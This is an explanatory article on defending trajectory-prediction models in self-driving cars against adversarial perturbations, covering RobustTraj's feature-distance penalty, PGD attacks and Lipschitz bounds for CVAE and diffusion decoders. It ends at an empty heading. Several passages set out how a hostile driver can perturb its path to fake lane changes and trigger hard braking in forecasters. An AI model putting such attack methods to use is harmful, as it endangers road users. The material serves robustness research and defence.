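# Lipschitz regularisation of encoder features in conditional trajectory models

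## Background: trajectory models, small perturbations and Lipschitz constants

A conditional trajectory model is a neural network that generates future positions or actions from an observed input, called the condition. In a self-driving car, the condition is the recent path of nearby traffic and the output is a forecast of its future path. In a robot, the condition may be a camera image and the output the arm's next movements. Small, well-chosen changes to the condition can cause large errors in the output. Lipschitz regularisation of encoder features aims to reduce this sensitivity by adding a penalty during training when a small change in the input produces a large change in the features that the model computes from it. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to vehicle forecasts as one part of its method, RobustTraj.

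A self-driving car may need to forecast the path of a car in the next lane. Its sensors supply that car's last few positions, the history $X$, and a trajectory model predicts its future positions, $Y$. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, used four past positions to predict twelve future ones on nuScenes, an urban driving dataset with two positions per second. The task is therefore to forecast six seconds from about two seconds of driving.

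The network's encoder $f$ turns $X$ (often together with the paths of other road users and a map) into a list of numbers, the context features $C = f(X)$. The decoder then computes a trajectory from $C$. It receives the history only through $C$, so a distortion in $C can pass directly into the forecast. The decoder usually also takes a random latent code $Z$, because the same history can lead to different futures. For example, a driver approaching a junction may turn or carry on. Different draws of $Z$ with the same $C$ give different futures.

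### Three ways to generate several futures

A conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE) splits the forecast into two stages:

$$p(Y \mid X) = \int p(Y \mid X, Z)\, p(Z \mid X)\, dZ.$$

The network uses the history to compute the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian prior $p(Z \mid X)$ over codes. To forecast, one draws $K$ codes from this prior and decodes each with the condition. Training needs an extra network that takes the true future as input and produces codes from which the decoder should be able to reconstruct it. A second term in the loss pulls these codes towards the prior, because the true future is unknown when forecasting and codes can then be drawn only from the prior.

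A conditional generative adversarial network (conditional GAN) draws $Z$ from a fixed standard Gaussian, regardless of the history. A generator turns $Z$ and the condition into a trajectory. A discriminator, trained alongside the generator, estimates whether a trajectory is recorded or generated, and the generator's loss falls when the discriminator gets this wrong. Cao and colleagues add the squared error of the best of the $K$ samples to the loss for both model types, to encourage variety.

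In *Stochastic Trajectory Prediction via Motion Indeterminacy Diffusion* (2022), Gu, Chen and colleagues train a diffusion model by corrupting a recorded pedestrian path with a known amount of Gaussian noise and having the decoder estimate that noise from the corrupted path, the step number and the encoder's features. To forecast, they start with pure noise and remove a little at a time until a path remains. *Leapfrog Diffusion Model for Stochastic Trajectory Prediction* (2023) describes the standard way to get several futures, which is to draw $K$ independent noise samples and denoise each one under the same condition. The starting noise therefore plays the role of $Z$. The context features enter at every denoising step, as they do in *DICE* (2023), where one embedding of history and map conditions the whole chain, so a distorted $C$ affects the path repeatedly. One cannot tell from the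 architecture whether the errors accumulate or later steps correct them, and Cao and colleagues tested only a CVAE and a conditional GAN.

### Scoring a forecast

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and true positions, and the final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last position. A three-step forecast with errors of 1, 2 and 6 metres has an ADE of 3 metres and an FDE of 6 metres. Two cruder measures are the miss rate, which is the share of cases in which the forecast strays from the true path by more than a set distance, and the off-road rate, which is the share of predicted trajectories that leave the drivable surface.

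When a model produces several samples per history, it is usually scored by best-of-$K$, which keeps only the sample nearest the truth. Cao and colleagues take the best of five and Gu and colleagues the best of twenty. This scoring is generous. If four of five samples put the neighbour in the wrong lane and the fifth is right, the ADE is close to zero, even though the four wrong samples would mislead a planner that has to act on all five. A larger $K$ can only lower the error, so figures with different $K$ are not comparable. Below, clean error means the error on unaltered inputs, and robust error means the error on attacked inputs.

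### An attack that consists of driving

Zhang and colleagues studied how a hostile driver could disrupt these forecasts. Their attacker drives one car near the self-driving car along a path that differs slightly from a normal one. The attacker replaces $X$ with $X + \delta$, where $\delta$ may shift each position by at most the perturbation bound $\varepsilon$. Speed, acceleration and the rate of change of acceleration must also stay within three standard deviations of their means in the dataset, so that a real car could follow the path. If a candidate perturbation breaks any of these limits, Zhang and colleagues scale down the entire perturbation by the smallest amount needed to meet them all.

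They set $\varepsilon$ to 1 metre by default because lanes in their datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7, which leaves a car in the middle of its lane about 1 metre of room on either side. A larger perturbation would start to look like a lane change, and forecasting one would then be correct.

The study covered three predictors: FQA, which uses positions alone; GRIP++, which adds heading; and Trajectron++, which adds vehicle dynamics and, in one version, a map. Pairing these with the datasets ApolloScape (urban), NGSIM (motorway) and nuScenes gave ten combinations, with 100 test scenarios from each dataset. On average the attack raised ADE by 167% and FDE by 150%. *DTP-Attack* (2026) points out that a trajectory has no class label to flip, which complicates the choice of what the attack should maximise. An attacker may also want an error in one particular direction, such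 as one that fakes a lane change, so Zhang and colleagues ran separate attacks that pushed the forecast left, right, forwards or backwards. In 62.2% of attacks the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres, half a lane, which they take as the point where the car's decisions are likely to change.

Their more detailed results come from ApolloScape:

| Attack by Zhang and colleagues | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Mean deviation, sideways / lengthways | Deviations above half a lane |
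|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast, $\varepsilon$ = 1 m | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m / 6.31 m | 53.6% |
| One forecast, $\varepsilon$ = 0.2 m | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m / 1.40 m | 27% |
| All forecasts over 3 seconds, $\varepsilon$ = 1 m | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m / 1.55 m | 22% |

In the second row, a fifth of the perturbation still produced more than a third of the rise in ADE, and shifts of at most 20 centimetres moved the forecast sideways by 1.31 metres on average. Some of this amplification comes from extrapolation itself and would occur without a neural network. A forecaster that only continues the straight line through the last two positions, half a second apart, would also amplify small shifts. If one position moves 0.2 metres left and the other 0.2 metres right, the estimated sideways speed changes by 0.8 metres per second, and the forecast three seconds later is off by 2.6 metres. A useful predictor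 has to respond to real changes of speed and direction, so nobody should expect a defence to eliminate the amplification.

These forecast errors can cause hard braking. In one scenario, with a perturbation bound of 0.5 metres, the forecast's average deviation to the left rose from 0.18 to 1.27 metres. The planning logic responded to the falsely predicted lane change with a deceleration of 12 m/s², which is harder than normal driving allows. Zhang and colleagues also reproduced a false lane change in a simulator against Baidu Apollo 6.0, a real driving system.

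Keeping the model secret offers little protection against attacks. A black-box search, which only queries the model for its outputs, did about as well on ApolloScape as one with access to the parameters. Zhang and colleagues optimised attack paths against one predictor and then tried them on another, where 90.25% still raised the error. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (2026) likewise calls the attacks remarkably transferable between models with similar training data.

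Good accuracy on clean data does not make a model much more robust to attack. Trajectron++ had the lowest clean error on all three datasets, yet under attack the simpler FQA did better on ApolloScape and NGSIM. Zhang and colleagues suggest that FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes earlier in the history have little effect. *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested other models, all with ADE and FDE below 0.08 on clean data, and attributes their differences under attack to how sensitive each model's output is to its input. *STEP* (2025) attacked four newer predictors and reports that performance generally deteriorated, though for three of them it deteriorated less after training on a larger and more varied dataset.

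These effects may be smaller when the perturbed histories must be physically realistic. In their main experiments, Cao and colleagues keep the bound $\varepsilon$ but drop the limits on speed and acceleration. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 metre, their attack raises the ADE of AgentFormer, a CVAE-based predictor, from 1.86 to 8.57 metres, whereas the attack of Zhang and colleagues raises it only to 3.34. Cao and colleagues attribute the gap to the extra constraints. If they are right, most of the added error in the setting without those limits comes from histories that a car could not produce, or at least not in ordinary driving.

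### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Most of these studies use projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a harmful $\delta$. PGD starts from a random perturbation within the bound, computes how the model's loss would change with each input coordinate, and takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the step leads outside the bound, PGD moves the perturbation back to the nearest permitted point. It then repeats the process from the new perturbation. PGD requires the model's gradients, and it returns the worst perturbation it found, which may not be the worst within the bound.

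Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem. In the present notation, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters and $\mathcal{L}$ for its loss,

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta,\, X+\delta,\, Y)\Big].$$

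The inner maximum is the attack on the current model, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. A very small value of the whole expression would guarantee a small loss for every permitted $\delta$, but in practice PGD only approximates the inner maximum. Mądry and colleagues argue that the approximation is good. For each of five images, they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points, and the final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. They concede that isolated points with much higher loss could still exist, and their evidence comes from image classifiers.

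Zhang and colleagues decided against adversarial training for trajectory models because it takes a lot of computation and generalises poorly from one attack goal to another. Cao and colleagues did use it, and the feature-distance penalty is an addition to it. There is room for such a penalty because the formula above contains only the loss on the final output and sets no explicit limit on how far the context features may move.

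### Lipschitz constants

The standard measure of how far they may travel is the Lipschitz constant. For a function $f$ it is the smallest $L$ such that

$$\|f(u) - f(v)\| \le L\,\|u - v\|$$

for all inputs $u$ and $v$. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a review of the subject, give this definition with Euclidean distance on both sides, and a variant with a different norm on each side for work on robustness. The choice of norm affects the numbers. If an attacker may shift each of the eight coordinates in a four-position history by 1 metre, the Euclidean length of $\delta$ can reach $\sqrt{8}$, about 2.8 metres. For a differentiable function with a single output, on a convex domain, Luo and colleagues note that $L$ equals the largest gradient norm anywhere on that domain. In one dimension that is just the steepest slope.

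This is the global constant. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021) defines the local Lipschitz constant as the same quantity over a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around one input. The local constant is never larger than the global one and can be far smaller.

For example, suppose an encoder has one input $x$, a car's distance in metres from the centre of its lane, and one feature. The feature rises with slope 0.5 everywhere except between $x = 1$ and $x = 1.1$, where the slope is 20. Such a feature might serve as a crude lane-change detector. The global constant is 20. If the car is at $x = 0$ and can be shifted by up to 0.5 metres, the global constant gives a bound of $20 \times 0.5 = 10$ on the change in the feature. The true maximum is 0.25, because the slope is 0.5 throughout this neighbourhood. If the car is at $x = 0.95$ and can be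 shifted by up to 0.2 metres, the neighbourhood includes the steep section, so the local constant is 20 and the bound is 4. An attacker can change the feature by at most 2.05, by moving the car to $x = 1.15$. An equal shift in the other direction changes it by 0.1.

A large Lipschitz constant therefore allows a small perturbation to change the features a lot, but does not guarantee that an attack will change the forecast. Some pair of nearby inputs has features that are far apart, but that pair may not be close to any real driving history. Even near a real history, an attacker has to find the right direction in which to perturb it. The forecast may also change little if the decoder gives little weight to the features that changed.

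Hardly anyone knows the true constant of a network of realistic size. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* shows that computing it exactly is NP-hard even for two layers. People usually report an upper bound instead, obtained by multiplying the constants of the layers. This works because the constant of two functions in sequence is at most the product of their constants. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed upper bounds for each of the eight weight layers of AlexNet, an image classifier. The values were between 2.75 and 11, and their product is about 790,000. The product grows exponentially with depth, and according to the textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024), it may be pessimistic because the gradients near a given input can be much smaller.

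Szegedy and colleagues concluded that a small upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant rules out adversarial examples, but a large one does not show that they exist. If a trajectory model's whole map from history to forecast had a constant of 2, a perturbation of size 0.2 could move the forecast by at most 0.4, in the norms used to measure the constant. Getting a trained network to have a small constant can be difficult, although *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021) argues that training for a small global constant may make a network's steepness more uniform, narrowing the gap between its global and local constants.

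## The feature-distance penalty and how a model is trained with it

RobustTraj adds a training loss that penalises how far the context features move when an attacker perturbs the history, but it puts no hard limit on the encoder's Lipschitz constant. Cao and colleagues introduced this loss because they considered ordinary adversarial training unstable for models that generate trajectories.

### Changing attacks and noisy features

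In adversarial training, the attacked histories change whenever the model's weights do. Early on, the most damaging perturbation in a scene may shift a car slightly to the left. Once the model adapts, PGD may find one that makes the car appear to brake. The model therefore never has a fixed set of attacked histories to learn, as it does with the clean ones.

The encoder can make this worse, because the ordinary loss doesn't limit how much its features change when the input changes. Cao and colleagues show in a short appendix lemma that, without a bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant, a bounded $\delta$ can change the features by any amount. The decoder would then receive features that vary widely for reasons unrelated to the true future. They argue that such features carry less information than the history itself, which makes $p(Y \mid X+\delta, Z)$ harder to learn. In the extreme case,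 the decoder would ignore the features and model only $p(Y \mid Z)$, generating plausible trajectories unrelated to the observed car. Clean forecasts would also get worse, because the same decoder produces them. The lemma shows only that the features can become this noisy, and the evidence for the rest of the argument comes from an experiment on handwritten digits.

### The penalty and the full objective

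The remedy is to penalise the feature change directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}} = d\big(f(X+\delta),\, f(X)\big),$$

where $d$ is the Euclidean ($L_2$) distance. Dividing this distance by the length of $\delta$ gives the factor by which the encoder stretched one particular perturbation. That factor can never exceed the local Lipschitz constant, so the penalty acts on a lower estimate of the constant, taken at a single perturbation.

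The full objective has three terms:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{total}}(X+\delta,\, Y) \;+\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}(X,\, Y) \;+\; \beta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}(X,\, X+\delta).$$

Together, $\theta$ and $\phi$ are all the trainable weights, including those of the extra network that a CVAE needs during training. The first term is the model's usual loss, computed on the attacked history. Its target is still the recorded future $Y$, on the assumption that a shift of at most $\varepsilon$ does not change where the car is going. The second term is the same loss on the clean history, with equal weight. The factor $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cao and colleagues use $\beta = 0.1$ after trying values from 0.01 to 10.

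### An attack without random codes

Before the model can train on $X + \delta$, PGD has to find a good $\delta$, and the random latent code makes this harder. The obvious attack draws $K$ codes, decodes each one and searches for the $\delta$ that maximises the error of the best sample, but its gradient then depends on which codes were drawn.

Suppose a model forecasts a car's sideways position as $h + 2z$, where $h$ comes from the perturbed history and $z$ is a standard Gaussian code. The true position is 0 and $h$ is currently 0.5. The squared error is $(h+2z)^2$, and its slope in $h$ is $2(h + 2z)$. With $z = 0$ the slope is $+1$, so PGD correctly increases $h$ and moves the typical forecast further from the truth. With $z = -1$ the slope is $-3$, so PGD wrongly decreases $h$. Taking the best of several samples doesn't help much, because the sample nearest the truth has the slope closest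 to zero, and that slope can have either sign.

The deterministic attack of Cao and colleagues removes the draw. It replaces the sampled code with the mean of the prior, which is also the most likely code under a Gaussian, and searches for

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\|\hat{Y}(\hat{Z},\, X+\delta) - Y\big\|^2, \qquad \hat{Z} = \mu(X+\delta),$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the decoded forecast and $\mu$ the network that computes the prior mean. The same $\delta$ now always gives the same gradient. Because $\mu$ also takes the perturbed history as input, the gradient covers both routes by which the history affects the forecast, through the context features and through the code. In a conditional GAN, the same rule would give a code of all zeros.

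Cao and colleagues compared the deterministic attack with two attacks on parts of the model. The latent attack maximises the change in the distribution of codes, and the context attack maximises the feature distance $d(f(X), f(X+\delta))$. Both damaged a normally trained model less than the deterministic attack did. RobustTraj therefore computes its penalty at a perturbation that maximises forecast error, which may not be the one that moves the features furthest.

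### One training step

With these parts in place, a training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of histories and futures from the recorded data and from a set of artificial trajectories described below.
2. Run the deterministic attack for two PGD steps. In the experiments $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 or 1 metre per coordinate.
3. Hold $\delta$ fixed and run the whole model on $X + \delta$, with the random codes restored. This gives the attacked features $f(X+\delta)$ and the first prediction loss.
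4. Run the model on $X$, which gives the clean features $f(X)$ and the second prediction loss.
5. Compute the distance between the two sets of features, multiply it by $\beta$ and add it to the two losses.
6. Compute the gradient of the sum with respect to the weights and update them. The next batch faces an attack on the new weights.

The penalty adds almost no computation, since both prediction losses already need the features it compares. Most of the extra computation comes from the attack. Two PGD steps and two training passes make roughly four forward and backward passes per update, against one in ordinary training. Cao and colleagues kept the attack short because every number of steps they tried above one gave similar robustness and clean error, though a single step gave a different result. They attribute this to adaptive step sizes, which let even a short attack use the full bound.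 For testing they used 20 steps, the point at which the attack stopped improving.

The training attack may perturb every vehicle in the scene, according to the *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal*, an unsigned page of replies to reviewers at the Conference on Robot Learning, where Cao and colleagues presented the method. One reviewer suspected that zigzag histories that no car could drive caused the loss of clean accuracy. The rebuttal gives results for a version trained on attacks that respect limits on speed, acceleration and steering. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, this version had a slightly better clean ADE than the original (2.10 metres against 2.14) but a worse ADE under attack (4.75 metres against 3.69). The rebuttal's explanation is that the constrained attack is weaker, so the model learns less from it. However, the test appears to have used the unconstrained attack, which favours the model trained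 on that attack.

### Extra trajectories from a bicycle model

Adversarial training tends to overfit, so Cao and colleagues add training data that they generate with a kinematic bicycle model, a standard simplification that treats a car as having one front and one rear wheel. The model's state consists of position, path curvature and acceleration. Choosing the acceleration and the rate at which the curvature changes produces a path that a real car could follow.

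For each vehicle, the procedure picks a direction at random (forward, backward, left or right) and optimises these controls so that the path deviates that way from the recorded one. A second loss discourages collisions by averaging $1/(\text{distance} + 1)$ over the other vehicles, so a neighbour 1 metre away contributes 0.5 and one 9 metres away contributes 0.1. A cap on the deviation keeps the vehicle in its lane.

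*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), which has the same lead author as RobustTraj, used a differentiable model of vehicle dynamics to make the attacks themselves realistic. In RobustTraj, the bicycle model shapes only the extra training data, and PGD then perturbs those trajectories like any others.

### A two-dimensional encoder worked by hand

A linear encoder with two inputs and two features is small enough to show how the penalty changes the weights. Let $X = (0, 6)$ be a car's last two positions along the road in metres, half a second apart, so the car is travelling at 12 metres per second. The encoder is $f(X) = WX$ with

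$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & 2 \\ 6 & -2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f(X) = (12,\, -12).$$

Suppose PGD returns $\delta = (0.5, -0.5)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.5$. This moves the earlier position forward and the later one back, so the car appears to have slowed to 10 metres per second. The attacked features are $f(0.5,\, 5.5) = (15, -8)$. They differ from the clean features by $W\delta = (3, 4)$, so the penalty is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$.

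The gradient of $\|W\delta\|$ with respect to $W$ is the unit vector along $W\delta$, here $(0.6, 0.8)$, times $\delta$ as a row:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.3 & -0.3 \\ 0.4 & -0.4 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Subtracting the whole gradient once, a far larger step than real training would take, gives

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 7.7 & 2.3 \\ 5.6 & -1.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W'\delta = (2.7,\, 3.6), \qquad \|W'\delta\| = 4.5.$$

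Three of the four weights have shrunk towards zero, but the 2 in the top right has grown to 2.3. That weight contributed $-1$ to the change in the first feature, which cancelled part of the $+4$ contributed by the 8. The penalty reduces the response to $\delta$, so it enlarges a weight when doing so makes that response smaller.

A perturbation that moves both positions forward by half a metre, $(0.5, 0.5)$, changes the features by $(5, 2)$ under the old weights. This is a distance of about 5.4, which is larger than the attack's. The new weights give the same change, because this perturbation is at right angles to $\delta$ and the update has no effect on it. PGD could easily have returned the perturbation with the smaller feature distance. For example, if the decoder uses only the second feature, $(0.5, -0.5)$ changes that feature by 4 and $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes it by only 2, so $(0.5, -0.5)$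 does more harm to the forecast.

The encoder's Lipschitz constant, which for a matrix is its largest singular value, falls from about 10.0 to 9.6. Before the update, the encoder stretched the attack's perturbation by a factor of only $5/\sqrt{0.5} \approx 7.1$. Over many steps, with new perturbations for new scenes, the updates will cover more directions, but only those that PGD finds.

### Why the objective needs all three losses

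The easiest way to reduce the penalty to zero is to set $W$ to zero, but any encoder that gives every history the same features also has a penalty of zero. Such an encoder is useless because a parked van and a car at 12 metres per second would receive the same forecasts, although their true positions six seconds later differ by about 72 metres. Both prediction losses would then be large, and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the lower penalty would be unlikely to offset them. The best-of-$K$ part of those losses guards against this less well than the rest, because a decoder that ignored the history could spread its samples over several common futures, and one would often land near the truth.

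Without the loss on attacked histories, the forecast might still be wrong even if the features moved very little, because the decoder could be sensitive to the small change that remains. Without the loss on clean histories, the model would train only on attacked ones, which keep changing, so Cao and colleagues added the clean loss to anchor the forecasts to a fixed distribution. With both prediction losses but no penalty, the clean and attacked features could lie far apart as long as the decoder turned both into the right trajectory. That may work for the perturbations used in training but fail for others.

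The encoder can still lower the penalty without changing any forecast if it scales all its features down and the decoder scales them back up.

### Earlier losses of the same kind

The idea of matching a network's response to clean and altered inputs comes from image recognition. Zheng, Song and colleagues (2016), in *Improving the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks via Stability Training*, were concerned with accidental changes such as JPEG compression, resizing and cropping, which could alter an image's features substantially. Their stability training minimises

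$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x),\, f(x')\big),$$

where $L_0$ is the loss for the original task, $x'$ is a copy of the image with Gaussian noise added to every pixel, and $\alpha$ plays the part of $\beta$. For features, $D$ is the $L_2$ distance, just as in RobustTraj. On 650,000 pairs of an image and its compressed copy, the share of pairs with a feature distance below 0.1 rose from 76% to 86%.

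Random noise regularises the encoder differently from an adversarial perturbation. In a linear encoder, the squared feature distance under Gaussian noise averages to the noise variance times the sum of all squared weights, so a squared version of this loss would amount to ordinary weight decay on the encoder. An adversarial $\delta$ reduces the encoder's sensitivity mainly in the directions that currently harm the output.

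Zheng and colleagues also computed the task loss only on the original images. When they used noisy copies to train a system that ranks similar images, its score fell from 7,312 to 6,300, and to 5,065 with twice the noise. With stability training, the score was 7,368. RobustTraj computes the prediction loss on attacked histories as well as clean ones, so it takes on some of the risk that Zheng and colleagues avoided. Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019), in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*, later compared stability training with data augmentation on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and included adversarial examples. Stability training matched or beat augmentation for specific distortions and depended less on the choice of hyperparameters.

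*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay, 2017) is a closer precedent. Its objective for image classifiers has the same three parts: a loss on clean images, a loss on attacked images and a penalty on the distance between their features. On handwritten digits, the penalty raised accuracy under an iterated attack from 60.2% to between 88% and 89%. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, the gain was modest, from 59.4% to 64.1% at the smallest perturbation bound, and Na and colleagues concede that the penalty was not sufficient there.

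They also tested whether the penalty's gradient should pass through the clean features too, which Cao and colleagues leave unspecified. One version pulls both sets of features towards each other, while the other treats the clean features as a fixed target and pulls only the attacked ones towards it. The two performed almost identically on the digits, at 88.5% and 88.9%, but they are not equivalent. In the two-position encoder above, treating $f(X)$ as fixed changes the gradient to $(0.6, 0.8)$ times $X + \delta = (0.5, 5.5)$. A small step along it would increase the distance, because the clean features depend on the same weights and also move.

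A reviewer of RobustTraj complained of limited novelty, and the *CoRL'22 RobustTraj Rebuttal* grants that parts of the method may resemble earlier research on other topics. The penalty is one of those parts. The deterministic attack, the bicycle-model data and the place where the penalty is applied are more specific to trajectories. Na and colleagues got their best results by penalising the last features before the classifier's output, so that as many layers as possible learned to ignore the perturbation. In a trajectory model, the penalty is applied to the context features, which come before the decoder, so it does not act on the decoder.

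## Mathematical analysis: what a bound on the encoder implies and what the penalty leaves unproved

A limit on how far an attack can move the features becomes a limit on the forecast only if the decoder has a finite Lipschitz constant as well. The encoder's part takes one line. If $L_f$ is its Lipschitz constant and $\Delta C$ the change in the features, then

$$\|\Delta C\| = \|f(X+\delta) - f(X)\| \le L_f\,\varepsilon.$$

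Since $\varepsilon$ limits the shift of each coordinate, $L_f$ must bound the ratio of the Euclidean distance between the features to the largest coordinate shift at the input. For a history of eight coordinates, $\sqrt{8}$ times the ordinary Euclidean constant is an upper bound on $L_f$. With $L_f = 2$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ metres, the features move by at most 1. How far the forecast moves depends on the type of decoder.

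### Two routes through a CVAE

A CVAE uses the features twice. They determine the mean $\mu(C)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(C)$ of the prior, from which the model draws a code

$$Z = \mu(C) + \sigma(C)\,\xi,$$

where $\xi$ is a list of standard Gaussian numbers and the multiplication is entry by entry. The decoder $g$ then computes the forecast $\hat{Y} = g(Z, C)$. A change in $C$ therefore reaches the forecast through the code and also directly.

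To isolate the effect of the attack, compare the clean and attacked forecasts under the same $\xi$. Let $L_\mu$ and $L_\sigma$ be the Lipschitz constants of $\mu$ and $\sigma$. The code then changes by at most

$$\|\Delta Z\| \le \big(L_\mu + L_\sigma \|\xi\|_\infty\big)\,\|\Delta C\|,$$

where $\|\xi\|_\infty$ is the largest entry of $\xi$ in absolute value. Let $L_Z$ and $L_C$ be the decoder's constants for its two inputs. Changing one input at a time and adding the two effects gives

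$$\|\Delta \hat{Y}\| \le L_Z\|\Delta Z\| + L_C\|\Delta C\| \le \big[L_C + L_Z\big(L_\mu + L_\sigma\|\xi\|_\infty\big)\big]\, L_f\,\varepsilon.$$

For example, if $L_C = 0.5$, $L_Z = 1$, $L_\mu = 0.8$, $L_\sigma = 0.2$ and the largest entry of the draw is 2, the bracket is $0.5 + 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.7$, of which 1.2 comes from the code. If the features move by at most 1, the forecast moves by at most 1.7 metres, measured as one Euclidean length over all its positions. Over twelve positions, the average displacement is then at most $1.7/\sqrt{12} \approx 0.49$ metres, so the attack can add no more than that to the ADE of this sample. The bound limits only how far the forecast moves, so if the clean forecast was already 3 metres wrong, the attacked one may be just as wrong.

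No single Lipschitz constant holds for every draw, because Gaussian noise is unbounded. However, the root-mean-square change in the code is at most $\sqrt{L_\mu^2 + L_\sigma^2}$ times the feature change. This factor is about 0.82 in the example, compared with 1.2 for the draw above.

The formula also shows that RobustTraj's deterministic attack cannot account for changes in $\sigma$, because it sets $\xi$ to zero. This removes the term with $L_\sigma$, so the search gets no gradient from $\sigma$. A perturbation that doubled the code's spread without changing its mean would scatter the sampled forecasts but leave the attack's objective unchanged.

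### When the codes differ as well

Barrett, Camuto and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders*, proved a bound of this kind for ordinary variational autoencoders, which reconstruct their input. Their decoder sees only the code, so there is no direct route. They also draw the clean and attacked codes independently, on the grounds that sampling may matter to whatever task uses the model. Two reconstructions of the same input then differ even without an attack, and a guarantee can only be a probability. If the decoder, the mean and the standard deviation have constants $a$, $b$ and $c$, the probability that the two reconstructions differ by more than $r$ is at most

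$$\frac{a^2\big(b^2\|\delta\|^2 + (c\|\delta\| + 2\|\sigma(X)\|)^2\big)}{r^2}.$$

Barrett and colleagues derive a second bound with a different dependence on $\|\delta\|$ and use whichever is smaller.

With $a = b = 1$, $c = 0$, $\|\sigma(X)\| = 0.5$ and $r = 2$, this expression is 0.25 with no perturbation and 0.5 with a perturbation of length 1. If $b$ is 10, a perturbation of length 0.1 raises it to 0.5. If the standard deviation is fixed in advance, the result doesn't depend on the input, so the same margin holds for every input. On handwritten digits, Barrett and colleagues found that their estimated margins depended much more on the Lipschitz constants than on the size of $\sigma$.

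Independent draws suit a trajectory model less well. At a junction, the car may turn in one draw and carry on in the next, and the two forecasts end tens of metres apart. If this difference is treated as a failure, the guarantee needs an $r$ too large to be useful. With shared codes, every clean sample has a nearby attacked counterpart, which also limits how far the whole distribution of forecasts can shift.

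### A recurrence for diffusion decoders

For diffusion models, the appendix of Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, follows a feature change through the denoising steps. They study planners that turn camera images into a path for the car itself, and the conditioning features again play the part of $C$. Starting from noise $\tau_K$, the decoder computes

$$\tau_{k-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}\left(\tau_k - \frac{1-\alpha_k}{\sqrt{1-\bar{\alpha}_k}}\; n(\tau_k, k, C)\right) + s_k z_k$$

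for $k = K, \dots, 1$. Here $n$ is the network's estimate of the noise in the current path, and $z_k$ is fresh Gaussian noise with scale $s_k$. The numbers $\alpha_k$ lie between 0 and 1 and set how much noise each step removes, and $\bar{\alpha}_k$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_k$.

Now run the decoder twice, with clean and with attacked features, and use the same random numbers in both runs: the same starting noise and the same $z_k$ at every step. Let $\Delta_k$ be the difference between the two paths at step $k$. The added noise cancels. The two noise estimates differ partly because the paths differ, by at most $L_\tau\|\Delta_k\|$, and partly because the features differ, by at most $L_n\|\Delta C\|$. Taking lengths gives

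$$\|\Delta_{k-1}\| \le A_k\|\Delta_k\| + B_k\|\Delta C\|,$$

$$A_k = \frac{1 + w_k L_\tau}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}}, \qquad B_k = \frac{w_k L_n}{\sqrt{\alpha_k}},$$

where $w_k$ is the factor that multiplies the noise estimate $n$ in the update above.

In an example with two denoising steps, and $A = 1.1$ and $B = 0.4$ at both, the two runs start from the same noise, so $\Delta_2 = 0$. Their paths differ by at most 0.4 times the feature change after the first step and at most $1.1 \times 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.84$ times after the second. With the same constants, the bound would be about 6.4 times the feature change after ten steps and 22.9 times after twenty.

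The shared-noise assumption is realistic for DiffusionDrive, one of the planners in the study, because it runs its two steps from a fixed random seed. DiffusionDrive uses a different update rule (DDIM), so the recurrence has the same form but different formulas for $A_k$ and $B_k$. If a planner drew new noise each time, the bound would apply only to matched pairs of runs, as it does for the CVAE.

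Bouzidi and colleagues conclude from the recurrence that diffusion decoders amplify feature changes, and that the amplification can grow exponentially with the number of steps. The recurrence cannot show this because it gives only an upper bound, and the true deviation may be far smaller. Suppose that for given features there is exactly one correct path, $m(C)$, and that the network estimates the noise perfectly. The last step then outputs $m(C)$ whatever path it receives, so the deviation from earlier steps vanishes. In the recurrence, the same step has $A_1 = 2/\sqrt{\alpha_1}$, which more than doubles the earlier deviation. The recurrence misses the cancellation because its derivation adds the sizes of the two terms, while the real update subtracts the estimated noise from the path.

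Bouzidi and colleagues also state that the decoder's factor never falls below one. But their own formula allows 0.84, as above, and even values close to zero if the noise estimate depends only weakly on the features. Whether deviations build up over the steps of a real planner therefore has to be measured.

### Planners that choose from a list

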